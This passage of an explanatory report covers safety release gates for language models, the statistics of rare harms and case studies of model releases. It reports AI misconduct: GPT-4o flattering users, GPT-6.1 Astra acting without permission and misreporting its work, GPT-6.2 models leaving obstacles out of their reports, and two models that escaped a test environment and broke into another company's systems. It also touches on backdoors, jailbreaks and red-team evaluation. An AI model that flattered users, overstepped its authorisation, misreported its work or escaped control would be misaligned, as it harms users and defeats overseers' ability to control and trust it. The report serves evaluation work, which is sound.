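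The tolerance is a limit on the largest average difference that the network could find between the two sets of scores. Because it is not in percentage points, the auditor needs some way to choose a sensible value. For a strict tolerance, Richter and colleagues used 0.0038, the difference they measured between Llama 3 8B and the same model with other sampling settings.

The first experiment set the tolerance to zero to check whether the method could detect any change at all. It compared Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral with versions fine-tuned to remove their safety training, ten for each model, by scoring the toxicity of their answers. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered versions took fewer prompts, often only hundreds. When the original models were compared with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below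 5%.

With the strict tolerance, the test also detected all five versions of Llama 3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. The most toxic of these was more toxic than a model trained to refuse less. The test detected changes less often as the researchers raised the tolerance towards each model's true difference. In a test of translation quality, it distinguished Llama 3 from a specialist multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

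A test that allows checking the results at any time is less sensitive for a given number of prompts. Kotawala estimates that the threshold for significance roughly doubles in this kind of test. Richter and colleagues warn that their test may miss highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates. Their examples involved fairly broad changes in toxicity, so a rise in violations from 1% to 2% in one category would probably take many more prompts to detect.

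An alarm also doesn't mean that the model has become less safe, because the test responds to improvements as well. The absence of an alarm doesn't establish non-inferiority either, since the auditor again assumes that nothing important has changed until the data contradict it. Any new release is supposed to change the model somewhere. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) similarly notes that an update can exceed a limit on how many answers may change overall just by doing what its developer intended. The betting test is therefore better suited to a model that should stay the same, such as a hosted model between announced updates.

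## Setting the gate and acting on a failed result

A statistical test can estimate how much a candidate's violation rate has risen, but the developer must decide how large a rise is too large and what to do after a failure. A gate can take four forms: an absolute ceiling, a comparison with the baseline, zero tolerance, or a warning that calls in a human reviewer. Most suites need more than one of these, because a single violation does far more harm in some categories than in others.

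### Ceilings, comparisons, zero tolerance and warnings

An absolute ceiling blocks any candidate whose violation rate exceeds a fixed figure, regardless of the baseline's rate. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, though it doesn't give the figures. Because a ceiling doesn't move with the baseline, it prevents a slow decline over many releases. But a sensible figure depends on how hard the prompts are. On the deliberately hard prompts in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), each of the four models broke the harassment policy at least 14% of the time, so a 5% ceiling would have blocked them all.

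Comparing a candidate with the baseline works better than a fixed ceiling on hard prompts, because both models get the same prompts, but a candidate can pass by matching a bad baseline. In the invented four-category results, self-harm violations rose from 2.0% to 4.2%, which would pass a 5% ceiling but fails a one-point margin. On illegal drugs, the baseline's violation rate was 9.0%, so a candidate with the same rate could satisfy the margin despite being far above the ceiling.

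Under zero tolerance, one violation blocks the release. This suits the most serious categories, such as sexual content involving children. A person has to confirm each flagged violation, because a grader with a specificity of 0.98 would wrongly flag about ten of every 500 acceptable answers. The rule also becomes stricter as the developer adds prompts. A model that violates the policy on one prompt in 1,000 would fail about 39% of the time with 500 prompts and 86% of the time with 2,000. The gate should also specify the number of prompts, or a team could improve its chances of passing by running fewer.

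A warning does not block the release by itself. It sends a result to people who read the answers and decide what to do, which is useful when the numbers are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. An invented gate that combines all four forms might look like this, where the "plausible rise" is the upper limit of the confidence interval:

| Category | Blocks the release | Calls in a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
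| Sexual content involving children | One violation that a person confirms | Any flag from the grader |
| Self-harm | Plausible rise above 1 point, or rate above 3% | Any measured rise |
| Harassment | Plausible rise above 2 points, or rate above 10% | Measured rise above 1 point |
| Over-refusal | Plausible rise above 2 points | Measured rise above 1 point |

### Who sets the gate and who may waive it

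The team that trains the candidate should not set the gate alone, because it knows the model's weak points and usually wants to launch. Specialists in each kind of harm can judge how serious a violation would be, and a statistician can check that the suite has enough prompts to enforce the margin. At Google, the internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews held-out test results and decides whether to release the model. This separates the decision from the development team, although everyone involved still works for Google.

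A company that builds on somebody else's model has to write its own gate, since the provider cannot know what would break the company's product. Choosing the thresholds is difficult, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they picked theirs by intuition. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, set most thresholds below what the system already achieved. For example, pilot runs had completed 92% to 95% of tasks, so the threshold was 80%. This prevents false alarms, but a fall of 12 points or more would be much too large to allow in a category such as self-harm.

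Any gate will sometimes fail a good candidate, so somebody needs the power to waive it. That person should be outside the development team and senior enough to stop a launch. It is sensible to rule out waivers entirely for zero-tolerance categories. For the others, the person who grants the waiver should sign a record before release that includes:

- the gate as originally written, and the result that failed it
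- which answers people read, from both models, and how they labelled them
- why the release is still acceptable, and any extra safeguard it depends on
- who approved the waiver and who disagreed
- when the waiver expires, and what evidence would end it sooner

Reviewers need to read the flagged answers from both models. Suppose they find that nine of the candidate's 21 flagged self-harm answers are false alarms. That leaves 12 violations against the baseline's ten, so the measured rise shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.4 and the candidate seems to be within a one-point margin. But if they also read the baseline's ten flagged answers and find four false alarms, the baseline has only six violations, and the rise is 1.2 points, which is still a failure.

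A waiver should not reset the baseline. If the developer releases a model with a self-harm rate of 4.2% under a waiver and then uses that model as the only baseline, the next candidate could reach 5% and appear to have worsened by less than a percentage point. Comparing the next candidate with the last model that passed avoids this.

### What to do after a failure

After a failed result, the team first needs to know whether the grader was wrong, the prompts were faulty or the model got worse. It should not rerun the suite until the candidate passes. A candidate with a 30% chance of passing on each run has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three runs.

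If the regression is real, the developer can retrain the model, change its system prompt, add filters, limit who can use it or cancel the release. Every option except cancelling changes what users receive, so the developer has to test the new configuration. Customers of a hosted model have fewer options because they cannot retrain it. Chishti and colleagues suggest that these customers adapt their prompts, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, then test again.

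### Automated gates in applications

Some teams let software make the release decision, but the published tests of such gates are small. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) wrote two faulty versions of the instructions for an application that uses GPT-4.1 to sort support tickets. One left out key safety constraints, and the other changed how the application routed tickets. Maiorano tested both versions on 60 cases from each of two ticket collections, and the gate rejected all four combinations.

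Two of the four planted faults were easy to catch. Without the safety constraints, policy compliance fell from 97% to zero on one collection and from 93% to zero on the other. In the subtlest case, compliance fell by two percentage points, routing accuracy by one and the overall success rate by three. With 60 tickets, two points is about one ticket, so a gate that reacts to such a small change would probably reject many harmless updates too. Maiorano tested no harmless updates, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen. Maiorano also describes policy compliance as a hard requirement, but even the unaltered application broke the policy on some tickets, so a zero-tolerance rule would have blocked it.

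*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* follows a marketing assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash through 38 test runs over four weeks. The gate had five thresholds, including a 95% pass rate on safety tests. It promoted versions that met all five, rejected those that fell below 70% of any threshold, and held the rest for engineers to examine.

The gate promoted 36 runs, rejected two and held none. It rejected the first two runs because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Removing the safety threshold would not have changed any of the 38 decisions, since the safety score never fell below 96%. The study is therefore evidence that a gate can catch a broken citation feature, but not that it can catch a safety regression. The 70% rule seems too lenient for safety, because a version could fail a third of its safety tests and still go to the engineers instead of being rejected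 outright.

Two people also judged 60 of the assistant's answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate on 67% of the answers and the other on 63%, which is little or no better than chance. Response time explains much of the disagreement, because 16 of the gate's 20 rejections in the sample were for slow answers, and a reader cannot tell how long an answer took. But a model grader also found faults, such as invented product features, in nine of the 40 answers the gate had accepted.

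Chishti and colleagues ran only 25 prompts, by hand, and call their test exploratory. The developers of the largest models have far more data, but people, not software, make their final decisions.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash: released after a manual review

When Google made Gemini 2.5 Flash generally available in June 2025, its automated tests found more violations than they had for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The increase was larger than for the preview version Google released in April. The table gives the change in violation rate from Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percentage points.

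| Automated test | April preview | June release |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Images with text answers | +9.6 | +12.9 |

Google's reviewers read the flagged answers and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". They found that the non-egregious cases mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work, such as historical fiction. Google had also trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to answer prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused. On the held-out tests, the new model's safety was similar to its predecessor's, including on child safety, and the council approved the release.

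The held-out tests are the best evidence for this decision, because the development team had not seen the prompts. The manual review is weaker evidence. False positives also affect the baseline, so they can explain the 8.7-point rise only if the grader wrongly flagged more of the new model's answers. That is possible, since the new model answered more borderline requests, but Google does not mention reviewing the older model's answers. Google also does not report the share of flags that were false or the violation rates themselves, which matter because a rise from 1% to 9.7% would be much more alarming than one from 30% to 38.7%.

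Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted in May 2025 that a recent Gemini model, presumably the preview, had raised alarms by doing worse on safety tests than earlier models. Google went ahead the next month with larger increases. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported much smaller changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with text violations up by 0.10 points and image violations down by 0.33. It described the losses as overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, much the same explanation Google had given for an earlier rise of 12.9 points.

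### GPT-5.2 Instant: released with a partial explanation

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025 with lower scores than GPT-5.1 Instant on harassment, hate and jailbreaks. The table shows these scores as violation rates. It also includes the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, whose harassment and hate scores OpenAI had published with GPT-5.1.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant |
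|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 25.5% | 16.4% | 23.0% |
| Hate | 19.4% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 15.0% | 2.4% | 12.2% |

OpenAI investigated the jailbreak result and attributed some of the errors to the grader. It said the rest appeared to be a regression on illicit requests, which it would look into for future updates. It did not explain the harassment or hate results, and wrote that the GPT-5.2 models "generally perform on par with or better than" their predecessors. GPT-5.2 Instant was much better in some categories. On mental health, for example, the violation rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%.

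The choice of baseline can determine whether a gate catches a regression. GPT-5.2 Instant lost most of what GPT-5.1 had gained on harassment and hate, but it was about as safe in those categories as GPT-5 Instant, the model from two months earlier. A gate that used only GPT-5 Instant as its baseline might have missed the loss. OpenAI gives no prompt counts for these categories, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the change could be due to chance.

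Other internal tests showed that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text, although its score for sexual content in the suite had risen slightly. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards around the model in ChatGPT. This is reasonable, but it protects only people who use the model through a product with those safeguards.

The next version also had known regressions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content and self-harm, and slightly worse on average across the disallowed content tests. In a trial with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. It then released the model, promising to monitor it and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. For sexual content, it again relied on safeguards in ChatGPT. The card has no section on jailbreaks, so it does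 not show whether OpenAI had fixed the earlier regression.

### GPT-4o: withdrawn after passing its tests

A candidate can also pass every test and be unfit for release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in offline tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided the good results outweighed the testers' doubts. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

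OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. In the first, it said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it described the release process and called the decision to launch a mistake. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measured results looked good.

No threshold would have stopped this update, because the suite had no category for the problem. The only warning came from people, who had no formal way to block the launch. A gate can provide one by requiring a written answer to any serious objection from a tester before release.

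### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks as an agent, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on how it reported its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends (*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

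The model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, meaning it gave up on tasks less often. Jain described a tradeoff between persistence and restraint. An agent that stops at every obstacle is not very useful, but one that never stops may do things the user did not authorize. This resembles the tradeoff between violations and over-refusal and calls for the same remedy, a separate limit for each, so that a gain in persistence cannot offset a loss of restraint.

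This is the clearest example of a regression stopping a release, but the press reports contain no scores. Outsiders cannot tell how far the model missed the threshold or whether OpenAI had set it in advance. OpenAI also had reason for caution beyond the test results, because two of its models had escaped a test environment that summer and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue to test GPT-6.1 Astra internally. This matters because most of the recent incidents had occurred during internal work, which a gate on public release does not cover.

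### GPT-6.2 Astra: changed before release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In a summary of the safety results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), OpenAI reported that both models resisted jailbreaks less well. It therefore changed which high-risk requests they would refuse, presumably making them refuse more. Mowshowitz commends OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly but says the change only partly solved it.

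OpenAI had put off fixing the jailbreak regression in GPT-5.2 Instant until a future update. This time it changed the models, which is closer to a gate's purpose. After such a change, the developer needs to repeat the over-refusal tests as well as the jailbreak tests.

OpenAI also reported that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This result is harder to reconcile with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for holding that model back. The new lapse may have been smaller or less serious, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without a published threshold.

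### Sound judgement or a gate that never binds

Releasing a model with a known regression can be reasonable. A suite with many categories will show some regressions by chance, graders make mistakes, and holding back every imperfect model would leave people using one that is worse in other ways. For example, people who discussed their mental health with a chatbot were probably better off with GPT-5.2 Instant than with its predecessor, even though it did worse on harassment.

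Developers also sometimes release a model with a known regression and fix it in a later version. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking with what it called "light regressions" on harassment, hate and sexual content, and said it was working on improvements. The harassment violation rate had risen from 18.5% with GPT-5 Thinking to about 25%. It fell to 14% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the next version, which also did better than both earlier models on hate and sexual content.

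The less favourable reading is that the gate never stops a release, because the developer can find a reason to go ahead whatever the result. Developers released Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant with known regressions on harmful content. The cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant do not state what result in these categories would have stopped the release. Tom's Guide quotes OpenAI as describing its published evaluations as "one part of our decision-making". That is a defensible way to use evaluations, but it does not make them a gate in the sense of a rule fixed in advance.

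The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI has acted on a bad result at least once. But the decision concerned the behaviour of agents, at a time when agents were causing public incidents, so it is weak evidence that a rise in harassment or hate violations would stop a release.

For those categories, the published results fit both readings. Developers could settle the question by publishing their thresholds and waivers with each system card. A few waivers for borderline results, with reasons that later tests confirm, would suggest good judgement. If every failure ended in a waiver, the gate would have no effect. A company can check this privately by counting how many of its last ten failed results delayed or changed a release, and how many of the waived regressions it had fixed by the date in the waiver.

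## How much a clean result proves about rare harms

A candidate that passes a zero-tolerance gate probably still has a true violation rate above zero, and a service with millions of users can produce failures too rare to appear in a test of a few hundred prompts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model violates the policy with probability p on each prompt. The chance of no violations on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

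(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if a model passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a candidate model answers all of them safely, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. The true rate could be far lower, but the test cannot rule out one in 174. If the prompts were representative of real requests, a service answering a million of those requests a day could produce about 5,700 unsafe answers daily.

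Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons who report no deaths in a series of operations that deaths can still happen. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The same arithmetic means that testing for rare failures takes a very large number of trials. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

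For a language model, the limit applies only to violations the grader can detect. If the grader catches 60% of all violations, the true violation rate could still be almost 1% after a clean result on 520 prompts.

### How much a clean result should change the odds

The rule of three gives a limit, but a developer may also want to know how strongly a clean result favours one belief about the model over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated violation rate, p. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

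Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass them all 77% of the time, so Λ is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44%. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, Λ is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%. The same clean result is therefore good evidence against a common failure and very weak evidence against a rare one.

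To find how many clean prompts would bring Λ down to a chosen threshold, τ, Kaur rearranges the formula:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)] ≈ −2 ln τ / p.

The table gives the results, which Kaur calls a claims ladder. The second row uses a different standard. It gives the number of prompts at which a model with the elevated rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

| What a clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
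|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would be under 5% likely at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The required drop in the odds of elevated risk depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on the starting odds. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs a clean result to cut the odds of elevated risk a hundredfold. If the same regulator already thought elevated risk a tenth as likely as acceptable risk, a tenfold cut would be enough.

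Any real budget limits how far a clean result can change the odds, and Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures. For harms that might be this rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

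The figure of 100,000 is an assumption. A developer with ten million prompts could move the boundary to about 1 in 7 million, though writing that many different prompts would be harder than running them. It may be more practical to have the grader also flag partial help, which is more common. This raises the measured rate and can make a rare category testable.

### When one violation outweighs a clean result

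Kaur also compares a clean result with a single violation. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, a single violation in n prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by about twice the factor that a clean result does. The table shows both multipliers for 520 prompts. A multiplier below 1 favours the acceptable rate.

| Elevated rate | No violations | One violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
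| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean result and a violation are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750. At lower rates, a violation is the stronger evidence. At 1 in 100,000, for example, a violation nearly doubles the odds, while a clean result hardly changes them. The rate at which the two are equally strong is inversely proportional to the number of prompts in the suite, and falls to about 1 in 144,000 with 100,000 prompts.

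Kaur correctly presents the clean result as the stronger evidence above the crossing rate, but this is easy to misread. A clean result outweighs a violation that points the other way only when the elevated rate is between 1 in 750 and about 1 in 375. Above that range, one violation in 520 prompts is also evidence of safety. For example, a model with a 1% violation rate would average about five violations, so one is fewer than expected.

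A violation that testers can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour, but clean answers, however many, cannot rule that capability out. For a severe harm, whether the model is capable of it at all may matter more than the estimated rate of violations.

### Better tests instead of longer ones

A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the test would probably have exposed an unsafe model. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the candidate, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, which cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to reduce the odds by the same factor.

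The campaign must also fail against most acceptable models. If it succeeded against 85% of them, one failed campaign would cut the odds that a model is unacceptable by only a third. If it succeeded against 90% of both acceptable and unacceptable models, a failure would provide no evidence. The attack success rate that red teams usually report does not distinguish these cases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support people's conclusions about which system is safer.

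These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Kaur suggests measuring the first percentage by running the same campaign against a reference model known to have the harmful ability. Measuring the second is harder because it requires models already known to be acceptable. The developer must also count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last answer.

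### Are public test suites large enough?

Kaur checked eight public suites against these standards. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 relevant prompts, and the largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to make a clean result unlikely when the true rate is 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed when it is 1 in 1,000. A model with that lower rate would produce a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59% on AdvBench.

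The suites do worse at comparing models. If one model violates the policy 1% of the time and another half as often, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with the SafetyBench subset. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,700 prompts per model. This estimate treats the two models' answers as separate samples, and a paired comparison usually needs fewer prompts.

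The audit's conclusions about the suites depend almost entirely on their size and on assumed violation rates. Two of the suites would leave the rate of harmful answers unknown even with a perfect score, however many questions they had. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

Developers' reports often lack the numbers for this kind of check. In nine published documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for example, states that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the report does not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the share of harmful answers, which is the rate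 users would care about.

### When trials are not independent

The formulas assume that prompts are independent, so a clean result proves less when the prompts come in groups of similar ones. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends reporting both the exact interval for the full number of prompts and a second interval from a statistical model of the grouping.

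Independence matters even more for agents, which can try a task many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test in which Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-step task. The testers had started the model ten times at each step, and it failed all 40 times. The reanalysis estimates how many attempts at individual steps the model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

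How much a clean result proves depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure makes the agent start over, it needs four successes in a row, and the clean result covers at least 169 attempts. The same result covers just ten if the agent keeps its progress, because it then needs only one success at each step. A developer who reports 40 failures without stating which case applies omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the result.

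Both figures rest on the assumption that an attempt is no more likely to succeed after earlier attempts than it was in the test. A shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose that in 10% of deployments the agent has an advantage that lets it pass every step, and that otherwise it always fails. Its chance of passing two steps in a row is then 10%. Testing each step separately would also show a 10% success rate, and multiplying the two rates would give a chance of only 1%.

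### When the rate varies from prompt to prompt

A suite usually collects one answer per prompt, which reveals little about any single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. They collected one answer per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

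| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grader errors may account for some of the increase. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of prompts that produce only harmless answers would receive at least one false flag in 10,000 tries. The higher temperature may also have contributed. Still, many requests with a clean first answer probably have a small chance of getting a harmful one on another try.

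Wording also affects the estimated probability of harm, which often changed by orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the target. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings.

Despite this variation, the rule of three still puts an upper bound on the average rate if a developer draws prompts at random from the requests of interest and takes one answer to each. The rate for a particular request can be higher than that bound, and a user who finds a bad wording can send it again.

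The rate of harmful answers also depends on the sampling settings. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to one prompt and found none harmful at temperature 0.7 but four harmful at temperature 1.0. They also developed a way to prove that the rate is above zero even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful answers. Their program searches the tree of possible answers, steering towards harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to the harmful answers it finds. The true rate is at least that total if the grader labelled the answers correctly.

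### The choice of hypotheses

Kaur's sample sizes assume that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. With an elevated rate of 1 in 100, it takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate. It would take 77 if the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated one, and 687 if it were nine tenths. A developer could therefore make a suite look more or less convincing by choosing the two rates after seeing its size, which is a good reason to write them into the gate.

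Conclusions also depend on starting beliefs, because a clean result contains so little information about rare events. Two common "neutral" starting assumptions in Bayesian statistics, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, give average violation rates of 1 in 522 and 1 in 1,042 after the same 520 clean answers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, conclusions are very sensitive to these assumptions. It proposes that assessors state only the prior knowledge they can justify, then use the least favourable starting belief consistent with it.

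Using the 95% upper limit for everything is not a safe alternative. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that such limits can lead to poor decisions later. For example, if one category has a clean result on 500 prompts and another on 5,000, the first has an upper limit ten times as high. A team that ranked risks by these limits would work on the less-tested category first, even if all its other evidence suggested the other was more dangerous.

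### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A developer can learn more from a limited set of prompts by estimating how likely each one is to produce a violation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A few prompts usually account for much of the risk, so the method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

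The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, at the high end. The developer fits a line to the ten scores and extends it. With 1,000 test prompts, the developer can extend the line to the score that only 1 in 100,000 prompts would exceed. Converting that score back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

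Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, 72% were that close, and some misses were large, with an average error of about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a clean result may not hold at scale, but not to enforce a narrow margin.

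The most important assumption is that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. This assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model or users found new uses for the product. The forecast also relies on only ten prompts, which may not include the worst kind of request. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken too much compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecast correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

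Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers that must be sampled by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a violation. The method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model cannot use it.

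They also used these estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so the unseen prompts probably included many new wordings of requests already in the test. Forecasting the worst case for an entirely new kind of request would be harder.

Other methods do not need an unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) sample only from the original model and use more of the sampling budget on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a violation. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, 2025) estimate a lower limit on how many times a model must answer a prompt to produce its first unsafe answer.

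Such estimates can fail without obvious signs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods for estimating the probability of events that occur between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion times in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, while another method tended to overestimate. A developer should therefore test an estimator on a failure whose rate is already known before trusting it on a failure that has never appeared.

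## Whether the suite predicts behaviour in real use

Even a large, well-graded suite can be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour after release, because its prompts may differ from what users send. Checking this requires comparing the suite's results with violation rates in real conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison for four models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. They tested two ways of predicting each new model's behaviour. One used the challenging prompts from OpenAI's suite, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. The other was deployment simulation, in which the new model answers a representative sample of past conversations.

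### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The candidate writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet defined.
4. The developer fixes a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for real use.
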